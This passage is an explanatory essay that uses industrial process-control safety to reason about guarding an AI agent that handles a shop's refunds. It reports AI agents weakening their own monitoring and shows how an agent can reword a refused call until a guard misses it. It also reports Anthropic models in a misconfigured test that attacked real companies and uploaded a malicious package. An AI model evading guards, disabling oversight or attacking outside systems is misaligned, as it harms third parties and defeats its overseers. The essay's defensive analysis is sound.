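Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, so the nine were worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. The items included many that people also disagree about, which makes them a poor match for a clearly fraudulent refund. But if the shop's two guards had the same correlation, the chance that both miss a dangerous call would be

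0.01² + 0.391 × 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.004.

That is 40 times the figure for independent guards, and lets through about three calls every two years.

Correlations between pairs of models may understate how often all of them fail together. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on 17 of the problems, or 5.2%, while a calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. No method of choosing among the models' answers could have got those 17 right. The count is small, and an error in the answer key would look the same as a shared mistake.

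A majority vote can even be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%. A guard system can make more use of that one correct model than an exam can, because it can block a call whenever any model objects. This also causes more false alarms, since fifteen guards that each stop 1% of harmless calls could together stop up to 15% of them, or 1,500 a day.

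Deliberate variety helps to some extent. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) found that groups of models selected for their differences gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks. On one set of hard science questions, wrong answers fell from 9.3 to 7.3 per 100. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems and combined the programs by majority vote. Groups of five achieved 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have given, and groups from a single model achieved less than 30%. In a well-known experiment by Knight and Leveson, programs that people had written separately also often failed on the same inputs.

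Using models from different companies is therefore weak evidence of independence. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) notes that suppliers train on overlapping public data and often build on common base models, and it recommends measuring the correlation again whenever a model changes. The two guards would also read the same customer email as the agent, so one well-crafted message might mislead all three.

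The process industry already has a cautious rule for equipment of this kind. According to IEC, if an ordinary control system does not meet the shutdown standard, a plant may assume only that it reduces risk by a factor of less than 10. The factor also depends on how independent the system is of whatever caused the problem. Under that rule, the shop's safety calculation would still include more than 36 dangerous calls a year with a guard model in place. The guard may do better in practice, but the owner should not multiply two guards' failure rates together without evidence that their errors are unrelated.

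### An agent that looks for another way

Using a failure probability also means assuming that the danger arrives at random. Unlike a reactor, an agent may search for a way round its shutdown system, even if nobody has given it a harmful goal, because trying another route after a refusal is part of how agents complete tasks. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports OpenAI's disclosure in October that some of its agents weakened internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks.

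If a guard misses 1 dangerous call in 100 and the agent rewords a refused call 100 times, the chance that at least one version gets through is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

if each attempt is independent. Near-identical attempts would have a lower chance, but an agent that learns from each refusal could have a higher one. The rule that a trip should not reset itself is useful here. After the guard blocks a dangerous call, it can suspend the agent until a person has looked at what happened, so that the agent gets one attempt instead of a hundred.

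Koelemij would forbid any AI or optimiser in a plant from changing trip settings, altering shutdown logic or bypassing safeguards. For the shop, this means the agent must not hold the payment gateway's password or be able to edit the gateway's code. A guard that runs on the agent's computer under the same account is independent only as long as the agent does not tamper with it.

### Spending caps and revocable credentials

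HSE prefers simple protective technology to complex technology, and the shop has simple options. A bank can refuse any payment that would take the day's refunds above $5,000. The owner can also give the agent a revocable credential, a digital key that a separate program cancels when refunds rise too fast. This second arrangement has the same three parts as the reactor's trip: the payment ledger is the sensor, the program is the logic and the cancelled key is the closed valve.

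| | Second language model | Spending cap at the bank | Revocable credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can stop | Any harmful call it recognises | Payments above the total | Every action that needs the key |
| What can defeat it | Misleading text, or a mistake it shares with the agent | Another payment account, or an error in the count | A second key, or a delay in cancelling |
| What it lets through | The dangerous calls it misjudges | Wrong payments below the total | Whatever happens before the key stops working |

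The bank checks refunds against the $5,000 cap by arithmetic, so rewording or repeating a request doesn't make it more likely to get past the limit. The cap still has to cover every way the agent can give customers money. If the agent can also issue store credit, which customers spend like cash, a limit on refunds alone is incomplete.

Cancelling a key takes time to work, so the owner needs to leave a margin for the delay. Some keys stay valid until they expire, even if cancelled, so a key that lasts an hour could let the agent keep paying refunds for up to an hour after the program acts. The owner also needs to test the cancellation, because a fault in it may not be visible until it is needed.

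*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) points out that a permission limit can block an action while the saved memory or rule that caused it stays active. For example, an agent that has stored a note to refund every complaint will try to issue refunds again once it has a new key.

The cap and the key offer little protection against harmful messages. A second language model is worth having for that purpose because it may be the only automatic check that can read the content. The bank's cap protects the money even if both models are wrong.

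### What the standards cover so far

The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), describes risks and available methods for three uses of AI. Engineers can put AI inside a safety function, use a conventional safety function to protect equipment that an AI controls, or use AI to help design safety functions. A guard model is an example of the first use, and the bank's cap resembles the second.

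A successor, TS 22440, is in preparation in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. The examples were still a committee draft when ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. *New Work Item Proposal*, from the British standards body BSI, shows that the guidance will again cover both AI inside safety functions and conventional protection around AI. BSI says the scope also includes how security threats can affect an AI system's safety, which is relevant to a guard that reads text from strangers.

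These documents concern physical safety, so they would not bind an online shop. Even in a plant, using a language model in the trip would be hard to justify. According to HSE's guidance, the existing standard already sets stricter requirements for components whose behaviour engineers can't define well. The guidance gives the example of ordinary programmable electronics, which are far more predictable than a language model.

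## Deciding what happens when the controller is taken off

A trip stops production, and restarting a reactor takes time and carries risks of its own. Plants therefore have simpler ways of operating for problems that don't call for a shutdown. Each of these fallback modes does less than the one above it and needs less equipment:

| Mode | What still works | What the plant loses |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser off | MPC keeps the plant within its limits at the last targets | Some profit, as prices and raw materials change |
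| MPC off | Basic loops hold their last setpoints | Coordination between loops, and planning around limits |
| Basic loops in manual | An operator sets the valves | Automatic correction of disturbances |
| Trip | The shutdown system | Production |

The plant can step down this way because each layer only sends targets to the layer below. If the MPC fails, the basic loops carry on with the last setpoints they received.

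Those setpoints may be too close to a limit for the simpler mode, though. On the ethanol column, better control let the plant run at an average purity of 74.54%, half a point above the limit. If that control failed and somebody went back to adjusting the column by hand at the same target, with the old spread of 2.495 points, about 41% of samples would fall below the limit instead of 4%. A fallback mode therefore needs its own setpoints, further from the limits, and the plant is more likely to cross a limit until it reaches them.

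### Losing a sensor

An MPC can often keep running when part of the plant's equipment fails. Qin and Badgwell list five aims of such a controller, and the last is to control as much of the plant as possible when signals and valves fail. In each round, the controller determines what it can still use. If a valve is fully open, the controller may only close it. If a basic loop is out of service, the controller stops sending it setpoints and treats its movements as a disturbance.

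Three of the products in the survey, DMC-plus, Connoisseur and RMPCT, distinguish critical from non-critical measurements. Suppose engineers have classed conversion in the heated reactor as non-critical, and the instrument that measures it fails. DMC-plus and RMPCT then use the model's prediction instead, which is 91.2% at the usual target. Without feedback on conversion, the controller keeps using 91.2% even if an ageing catalyst lowers the true figure to 90%. After a set time without a reading, RMPCT stops controlling conversion. If engineers have classed temperature as critical and the thermometer fails, DMC-plus and RMPCT immediately switch off the whole controller.

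These rules help only if the software detects the fault. Most products in the survey, from around 2000, detected only readings outside preset limits, so they generally missed an instrument that had drifted but still gave plausible values. A gauge that sticks at a normal level, as the one at Buncefield did, could pass the same check.

Partial failures also create too many situations to test in practice. If each of 20 valves may be in or out of service, there are over a million combinations. Some leave the controller with two outputs that it can control independently only by making huge moves. Checking every combination beforehand is nearly impossible, according to Qin and Badgwell, so the products check for this problem while they run and give up some precision to avoid the huge moves.

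### Handing over without a jolt

The controller's own computer may also freeze, so engineers have the MPC change a number in the basic control system every few seconds, a signal called a heartbeat. If the number stops changing, the basic loops switch to fallback setpoints. FirstEnergy's operators had no such warning in 2003 when their alarm program stalled. A heartbeat shows only that a program is running, so a controller with a bad model can still send a normal heartbeat.

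The handover can disturb the plant. Suppose an operator has set the cooling valve to 62% open by hand, while the idle controller's calculation, based on old errors, gives 40%. Switching the controller on would suddenly close the valve to 40%. To prevent this, the idle controller keeps adjusting its record of past errors so that its output matches the valve's actual position. Engineers call this bumpless transfer. Google likewise let its data-centre operators switch smoothly from AI control to the ordinary rules at any time.

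If the electricity or compressed air that moves a valve fails, a spring pushes the valve to a position engineers have chosen. A valve that supplies steam to heat a reactor would normally fail closed, and one that supplies cooling water would normally fail open. The spring needs no signal or working computer, but the engineers have to know in advance which position is safe.

Grids also have an automatic fallback: if the frequency falls too far, relays disconnect blocks of customers before the generators trip. On a 50 Hz grid, this load shedding typically starts at about 49 Hz, and more blocks are disconnected if the frequency keeps falling. The right fallback depends on what has gone wrong. In Spain's 2025 blackout, the problem was high voltage, which load shedding tends to make worse.

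A solar inverter that loses contact with the network company falls back on its default export limit. In the earlier example, that default can't be higher than 3 kW per home, because an internet outage might cut all 20 homes on the street off from the company at noon on a spring day. On a hot afternoon, when the street could accept 10 kW from each home, a home that has lost contact can still export only 3 kW.

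### Stopping halfway through a refund batch

Suppose the shop has sold 100 kettles that can catch fire, and its agent has to refund $40 to each buyer. For each order, the agent merges any duplicate customer records, marks the order as refunded, sends the money, and emails the customer to stop using the kettle. Partway through, the owner notices that the agent is paying $60 instead of $40 and cancels its key. The agent stops during the 60th order, after marking it as refunded but before paying.

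The agent can't do any more damage, but the shop is not in a safe state. The first 59 customers have too much money, and the 60th has none, although the database records a payment. The last 41 don't know that their kettles are dangerous.

Reversing the order of the steps creates a different problem. If the agent paid first and was stopped before it updated the database, the customer would still be recorded as unpaid, and a restarted agent would pay again. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) identifies such repeated actions as one of the most serious recovery failures, and found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined had any rollback mechanism. The usual remedy is to give each refund a unique number and have the payment provider ignore a second request with the same number. Such a request is called idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect.

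Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort tool calls into five classes according to what it would take to recover from them. Applied to the shop, the classes might look like this:

| Class | Example in the shop | Suggested rule |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Looking up an order | Act freely |
| Restorable | Changing an internal order status, with the old value saved | Act, then notify |
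| Compensable | Ordering stock that the shop can cancel for a fixed fee | Ask, or use an approved budget |
| Hard to recover | Paying the wrong customer | Ask each time |
| Irreversible | Emailing a customer's address to a stranger | Never without explicit permission |

An action is restorable only if somebody has saved the old state, the agent can put it back without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The order statuses may meet all three conditions. The merged customer records meet them only if the agent kept the originals. The overpayments are harder to recover, and asking 59 customers to return $20 each may lose more goodwill than the $1,180 is worth.

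Even restoring a saved copy can destroy later work. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, restoring a file to its state before the agent's edit erased a later edit by somebody else in all eight cases. A method that compared the versions kept the later edit in the four cases where the edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, it left the file unchanged for a person to sort out. Deleting a database table that an agent had created left the database looking exactly as it had before the agent acted, but it also destroyed a row that somebody had added since. The shop should therefore restore a record only if the record still holds the value the agent wrote. Otherwise, it might overwrite an address that a customer has since corrected.

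Sorting actions into classes takes judgement. Sufi, with help from an AI, reviewed 148 of the project's draft ratings and agreed with 75. Sufi put most of the others in a stricter class, partly because of different assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. Sufi was also a co-author, so the review was not independent.

### Checkpoints, staged commits and approvals

A checkpoint is a saved state that a system can return to. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes the agent's own state, such as its notes and context, from the state of the world. Restoring the agent's memory to its state before the batch would erase its record of the 59 refunds but would not bring back the money. The payment ledger therefore has to stay outside the checkpoint, and the agent has to read it before continuing.

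Database engineers use sagas to handle long tasks. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) describes a saga as a series of small transactions, each paired with an operation that compensates for it. If a later step fails, software runs the compensating operations for the completed steps, usually in reverse order. Some agent systems have a language model choose these operations. *RAC* criticises this because the model may generate an operation that doesn't exist or fill in the wrong details, which would add a second error to the one being fixed. If several agents are working, undoing one agent's steps may also interfere with what another has done since.

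Staging avoids much of this by delaying the steps that are hard to reverse. The agent first lists all 100 proposed refunds without paying any of them. Software adds up the list and finds a total of $6,000 instead of the expected $4,000, so the owner can correct the amount before any money moves. Once the owner approves the list, a simple program pays ten customers at a time and checks the ledger after each group. If something still goes wrong, it affects ten customers instead of 59. Similarly, holding ordinary emails in an outbox for ten minutes gives somebody a chance to cancel them.

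The owner can also require approval for each irreversible action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about a million tool calls by agents built on its models and estimated that only 0.8% were irreversible. At that rate, a shop with 10,000 tool calls a day would have 80 to approve. But the rate may not fit a shop whose agent writes to customers, because nearly half of the tool calls were for software engineering, and Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer. Waghmare and Sufi also class messages meant for outsiders as irreversible. If the shop's agent answers 2,000 customers a day and a person spends 30 seconds checking each reply, approval takes about 17 hours of work a day.

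Waghmare and Sufi replayed 1,209 harmless agent runs and found that their approval rules would have interrupted them 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. Of the 770 runs that had originally succeeded, only 119 would have needed no approval. The rules would also have paused all 29 attack actions that the researchers could trace, compared with 18 for a rule that mainly required approval for changes. All 11 extra catches came from treating web requests as a possible way to leak data. The replay can't show whether a person would have refused to approve the attacks.

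### Shrinking the agent's permissions in steps

A plant has several modes between full control and a trip, while the shop's agent is so far either on or off. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) proposes intermediate steps based on operations research, the mathematical study of how to run things like supply chains and hospitals. Software watches for warning signs such as near misses, growing queues and an agent that keeps hitting its limits. If one passes a threshold, the software narrows what the agent may do. If the problem persists, a cautious fixed policy takes over, and if the risk stays high, a person has to authorise each commitment.

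In the shop, the owner might cut the maximum refund from $100 to $20 after the agent has reached its hourly cap three times in a day. If it keeps reaching the cap, ordinary software could take over, sending standard replies and reordering each product up to a fixed stock level. Dai and colleagues suggest this kind of reordering rule as the fallback for supply chains. The rule serves the same purpose as a basic control loop because it needs no language model and the owner can predict what it will do.

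The owner has to choose how quickly to restrict the agent. Suppose a warning sign gives a false alarm in 1% of hours. Acting on every alarm would restrict a healthy agent about once every four days. Waiting for two alarms in a row would cut this to about once in 14 months, if false alarms are independent, but would leave a faulty agent unrestricted for another hour. If the agent is capped at five $100 refunds an hour, that hour costs up to $500, which the shop may accept, but an extra hour is far too long for an agent that could email the whole customer list.

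Dai and colleagues propose a design but report no tests of it on working agents. The design also depends on warning signs that appear before the harm. Money and queues provide some, but an agent can reveal a customer's secret without warning in its first message of the day. Dishonest customers could also trigger the restrictions on purpose by flooding the shop with claims, which would leave honest customers with the slower service.

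### People who have to take over

The last steps in both the plant and the shop rely on a person. Bainbridge (1983) argues in *Ironies of Automation* that automating industrial processes can expand the problems with human operators instead of removing them. Designers automate what they can and leave operators an arbitrary collection of tasks. An operator who has only watched the process for years loses the skill of controlling it and may make it oscillate after taking over. Because operators usually take over when something is wrong, they need more skill than usual to do it.

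They also need to know what is going on. In the earlier example of a reactor without cooling, a response came too late if it took more than about seven minutes from 100 °C. An operator who hadn't been following the temperature would have to spend part of that time finding out what had failed. The person who takes over the kettle recall has more time, but has to use the bank's records to establish who received what, because the agent's database is wrong about the 60th customer.

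*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people supervise an AI agent. Thirty-six people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed the mistake in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5.

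Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden mistakes and advanced programmers fixed 57%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This fits Bainbridge's argument, because experience supervising agents did not substitute for knowing how to do the work. However, there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden mistakes in tasks right after one where the checks had failed. When a task with correct code came in between, they caught only 1 of 11. With so few cases, the size of the drop is uncertain. But mistakes were far more common in these tasks than they would be in the shop, where one tool call in 10,000 is dangerous, so a reviewer there would have much less reason to stay alert.

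Asking a person to review every request can be less safe than asking them to review a few, as *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of dangerous requests when seeing 20 requests a day, but only 30% when seeing 500. If software picks 20 of the 500 and includes the dangerous one 80% of the time, the reviewer catches 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of dangerous requests, compared with 30% when reviewing all 500. An attacker could exploit this by generating harmless requests until the reviewer stops reading, a danger that *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also mentions.

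Experienced users of AI agents are already less likely to approve each step individually. Anthropic found that newer users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring, though the figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Watching and interrupting suits programming, where people can usually reverse a bad edit, but it is of little use once an agent has sent an email.

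The shop can at least keep its staff in practice. If they handle one in twenty refunds themselves, they stay familiar with the payment system and with what a normal claim looks like. This uses some of the labour the agent was meant to save.

### When stopping causes harm

Doing nothing always satisfies a rule that only forbids actions. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models includes a short list of things the model must never do. Anthropic points out there that refusing to act always complies with the list, but acknowledges that too much refusal has serious drawbacks. Doing nothing can, however, break a limit on outcomes. If a reactor produces heat and has to stay below a temperature limit, a controller that stops cooling it will break that limit. Similarly, the simulated car in ReGuard needed a way to steer out of danger as well as a guardrail that could stop the agent.

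The harm a stop causes depends on what happens while the agent is off. If it was writing a sales report, the report is late. If it was paying five refunds an hour, a two-day stop delays 240 refunds, which annoys customers, but the shop can put that right. If it was warning people about dangerous kettles, 41 households may keep using them. For that job, a safe fallback has to keep sending the warnings.

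Sending the warnings doesn't require an agent. The owner can approve one message, and an ordinary program can send it to all 100 customers before the agent starts on the refunds. The emails can't be unsent, but that is no reason to hold them back, because the greater danger is that customers don't get them.

The shop also needs two ways to stop the refunds. For routine maintenance, the agent can finish the current order and then pause, so that no customer has a record of a refund that never arrived. If the agent is sending money to a fraudster, the owner should cancel its key immediately and repair the unfinished order afterwards.

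## Testing a controller and extending its authority in steps

Operators can try out a new controller when the plant has a working fallback, because they can switch back to the old one at any time. Even so, engineers test a new MPC in several rounds before they let it move a valve.

### Commissioning a predictive controller

The work starts with a short pre-test. According to Qin and Badgwell, engineers step each input to find faulty instruments and badly tuned basic loops, learn how long each output takes to settle, and collect data for a first rough model.

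Engineers then run the main test, in which they deliberately change the inputs in steps and build the model from the plant's responses. The test takes days because they have to wait for the plant to respond to each step. With 20 inputs, ten steps each and an hour per step, moving one input at a time takes 200 hours, or more than eight days.

The steps also have to be large enough that the plant's response is at least six times its ordinary fluctuations. If the temperature of the heated reactor wanders by half a degree on its own, each step has to move it by at least 3 °C. From the usual 98 °C, an upward step would take the reactor to 101 °C, above the 100 °C limit. The operators therefore have to run the reactor cooler during the test and lose some production.

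Once engineers have a model, they connect the controller to a simulated plant. They change its targets, add disturbances and push it against its limits. They also make the simulated plant differ from the controller's model on purpose. Suppose the controller believes that each unit of heating adds 4 °C, and at every step it tries to correct the whole temperature error at once. If each unit really adds G degrees, then

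new error = old error × (1 − G ÷ 4).

A more cautious controller might make only half the calculated correction, which replaces the 4 in this formula with an 8.

| True effect of one unit of heating | Full correction | Half correction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | The error disappears in one step | The error halves at each step |
| 6 °C | The temperature overshoots, then settles | The error falls to a quarter at each step |
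| 8 °C | The temperature swings back and forth forever | The error disappears in one step |
| 10 °C | The swings grow | The temperature overshoots slightly, then settles |

The cautious controller is slower when the model is right, but it stays stable until the true effect reaches 16 °C. Several MPC products offer this trade-off through a penalty on large moves.

Next, the controller runs on the live plant without any authority. It reads the instruments, predicts what will happen and calculates its moves, but the moves aren't sent to the valves. Engineers compare the predictions with what the plant does, which can expose a mislabelled instrument or a disturbance missing from the model. This comparison is a poor test of the gain, though, because engineers can't estimate the gain from the readings while the heating stays at its usual setting.

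Finally, engineers close the loop, often with narrow limits on each valve at first, and adjust the tuning as they watch the response.

In the simple example, a few simulations can cover many conditions. If the loop is stable when a unit of heating adds 3 °C and when it adds 6 °C, it is also stable for every value in between. This shortcut fails for some real controllers, such as the one that was stable after a disturbance of 1.70 units but not after 1.75. Tests also can't cover every combination of failed valves and instruments, and a two-week test in spring doesn't show how the plant behaves in August. Some checks therefore continue after commissioning. For example, the product DMC-plus switches itself off if its plan would not bring the plant close to the steady target.

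### From advice to control in Google's data centres

Google gave a learned controller authority over data centre cooling in two main stages. In 2016, neural networks began recommending settings for the cooling systems, and operators decided whether to apply them. The operators learned some useful practices this way, but *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that applying the recommendations took too much effort. By August 2018, the system controlled the cooling directly in several data centres.

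Every five minutes, the system takes readings from thousands of sensors and predicts how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. It discards actions whose predicted outcomes are too uncertain and checks the rest against limits that the operators have set. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action against a second set of limits. If the AI breaks a limit anyway, control switches automatically to a neutral state. Google also confined the system to a narrower operating range than it might have used, and accepted smaller savings as a result.

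By Google's own figures, energy use per unit of cooling was 12% below its earlier level when the system first took control, and about 30% below it nine months later. Gamble and Gao attribute the improvement to more training data, which grew from roughly 12 million examples to over 80 million. Because the comparison is with past performance, some of the gain could have come from other changes made in the meantime.

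### A fairer comparison, on alternate days

A later trial dealt with that problem. In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) adapted Google's method to a university campus and a complex with shops, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the learned controller and the building's ordinary rule-based controller took charge on alternate days. The researchers ignored the first two hours after each switch and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

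The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. These results also come from companies with a stake in them, since most of the researchers worked for DeepMind or Google and the others for Trane, which supplied the ordinary controller. But the two controllers ran on alternating days, so it is hard to attribute the savings to the weather. Engineers had also tuned the ordinary controller before the trial, so an average building might save more.

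Savings grew over time here as well. Luo and colleagues offer three possible reasons: more data, software fixes during the trial, and autumn weather that left more room for improvement. They couldn't tell how much each contributed, and the rise in Google's savings from 12% to 30% may also have had more than one cause.

The controller had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on their results, such as water temperatures. It could guarantee that it met the limits on actions by discarding any action that broke one. For the limits on results, it relied on predictions from several trained networks and added a margin that grew with their disagreement. It still broke some of these limits at times, about as often as the ordinary controller did. Some limits were too tight for either controller to meet. The building managers could easily recognise a bad situation, but they had never had to write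 all their limits down as exact rules. Sometimes the rules they wrote left the controller with no permitted action.

The team had no accurate simulator, and the old controller followed fixed rules, so many of its settings hardly ever changed in the historical data. Networks trained on that data often made no use of the settings and still predicted energy use well. This is the weakness of testing a controller without authority, since a model can predict well without having learned what its own actions do. The researchers therefore tested the model on questions such as how energy use would change if the chilled water were half a degree Fahrenheit warmer, and compared the answers with what engineers expected.

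### Learned controllers in chemical plants

ENEOS Materials has used a learned controller for more than four years to run a distillation column at its plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two of its valves by hand about every 15 minutes, because conventional control could not keep the liquid level steady while making full use of waste heat.

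*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by the supplier, Yokogawa, describes how the controller gained authority in stages. It first learned on a simulator, and engineers sent it back for more training if they couldn't explain its behaviour. For the next six months, it only recommended settings, and operators manually entered the ones they accepted. It then took direct control within fixed limits, but the existing alarms and interlocks stayed active and operators could switch it off.

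Before the first run under direct control, engineers also checked what the controller would have done during past problems at the plant. Yokogawa (2022) reports that the run lasted 35 days in early 2022 and that every product met its specification. The controller then worked for almost a year, while the outdoor temperature varied by about 40 °C, according to Yokogawa (2023). The same model stayed in use after the plant was modified during a maintenance shutdown. Yokogawa says steam use fell by 40% compared with manual control, counting only the steam that had been used to maintain the liquid level. ENEOS says the model has caused no problems in four years. All of these are company claims, and the comparison is with earlier manual operation, whereas the building trials alternated control methods from day to day.

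Evonik Oxeno has stopped at the advice stage. Its system, COMPAS, recommends how to run plants that separate 1-butene from similar molecules. Past records cover only a fraction of the conditions a plant can meet, so engineers trained COMPAS's models on more than a million simulated conditions. In November 2026, Evonik reported that the system was in use in Marl, Germany, and Antwerp, Belgium. Its recommendations appear on a dashboard, and operators decide whether to follow them. The company claims that the system cuts steam use by about 6% for the same output and CO₂ emissions by over 8.8%.

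### What 3,000 runs without a failure show

At the operators' old pace of one adjustment every 15 minutes, the 35-day run at ENEOS would amount to 3,360 adjustments. It is tempting to treat these as 3,360 successful tests. If each test fails with probability p, and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n tests is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If a system's failure rate is about 0.1%, it has a 5% chance of completing 3,000 tests without a failure. A system that failed more often would show at least one failure in over 95% of such trials. When 3,000 tests produce no failures, statisticians therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. For n tests without a failure, the upper limit is about 3 ÷ n.

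| Failures seen | Upper limit after 3,000 tests | Tests needed to show a rate below 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 30,000 |
| 1 | 0.16% | 47,000 |
| 2 | 0.21% | 63,000 |

Whether 0.1% is good enough depends on the action. If the shop's agent pays 120 refunds a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means one wrong refund about every eight days, and each costs at most $100. If the agent also answers 2,000 customers a day and reveals somebody's address in 0.1% of its replies, it leaks two addresses a day. To show that leaks happen less than once a year, the owner would need about 2.2 million test replies without a leak. The same 3,000 tests might justify letting the agent pay refunds but not letting it write to customers unsupervised.

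The tests also have to be independent. Suppose the 3,000 runs consist of 30 scenarios, each repeated 100 times. If repeats of the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together, with a correlation of 0.3, the formula that reduced nine AI judges to about two votes gives

3,000 ÷ (1 + 99 × 0.3) ≈ 98 effective tests.

The upper limit is then about 3%. If every repeat of a scenario gives the same result, there are effectively only 30 tests, and the limit is almost 10%. The adjustments at ENEOS all came from one column in one winter, so they count as far fewer than 3,360 independent tests.

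Finally, the result holds only for conditions like those in the tests. Engineers can sometimes justify extending a result from a few tested values to all the values in between, as with the heated reactor. The shop's owner can't do this with messages, because an agent may handle two complaints correctly and mishandle a third that combines phrases from both.

The owner can still copy the stages. At first the agent could draft replies that nobody sends. This tests only the first message of each conversation, because customers can't respond to drafts they never see. Next, staff could review each draft and send the good ones. That covers whole conversations, but reviewers miss mistakes. If staff catch 40% of bad drafts, about the share of hidden errors that people fixed in the experiment with coding agents, 3,000 drafts without a correction show a failure rate below 0.25%, rather than the 0.1%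 they would show if staff caught every bad draft. After that, the agent could pay refunds of up to $20 by itself, and later up to $100.

### A test environment connected to the real internet

These stages assume that a system under test can't do any harm. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that this had not been true of some of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a Claude model has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but a set-up error had left it connected. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that ran the environment, knew about the connection.

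Anthropic eventually found four incidents:

- The fictional target in one exercise had the same name as a real company. In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company, and it gained access to a database with several hundred rows of data.
- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. The model used passwords or keys stolen from one of them to get into a security company's systems.
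- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the company was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems in January, after trying to abandon its task. The first search of the records missed this case.

Anthropic began looking in July, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. By then, the earliest of the first three incidents was about three months old. Two of the affected organisations had noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them.

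The first search covered 141,006 runs, and in six of them a model had attacked real systems. That is about one in 23,500, but most runs probably never put the model in the situation that led to the attacks, with an open connection and a target it couldn't reach. Anthropic later simulated similar conditions for *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These rates are likely to be higher than in a fixed test, because another AI was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour. Even so, the failure rate averaged over ordinary runs was clearly a poor guide to how models would behave in this situation.

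A language model may act differently if it thinks it is being tested, so its behaviour in a test can be either worse or better than in real use. An MPC, by contrast, calculates the same moves for a simulated reactor as for a real one if the readings are the same. In every simulated run where Mythos 5 did serious harm, its written reasoning correctly treated at least part of the situation as fake. It mistakenly gave the same reason in the real incident.

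Anthropic also revised its explanation of the cause. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that their reasoning was biased towards that belief. When researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it more obvious that the model was on the real internet, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed this, because none combined mixed evidence about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

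Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify the isolation before every evaluation, to confirm that the task can be solved, and to run a monitor that ends any run that goes out of bounds. It also wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of as facts about the environment. This is a sensible change, because an instruction still applies when a misconfigured network would make a statement of fact false.

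### Safety cases that hold within a stated envelope

Engineers bring this kind of evidence together in a safety case. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a safety case as a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. It consists of a claim, the evidence, and an argument that connects them.

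For the shop, one claim might be that the agent can't pay out more than $5,000 a day in refunds. The argument is that the bank refuses anything above that total, and the evidence is a daily test payment that the bank should reject. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests relied on a similar claim, that the tests could not affect outside systems, and the argument was that the environment had no internet access. But the evidence was missing, and trying to load an ordinary web page from every machine before each run might have shown that the argument was false.

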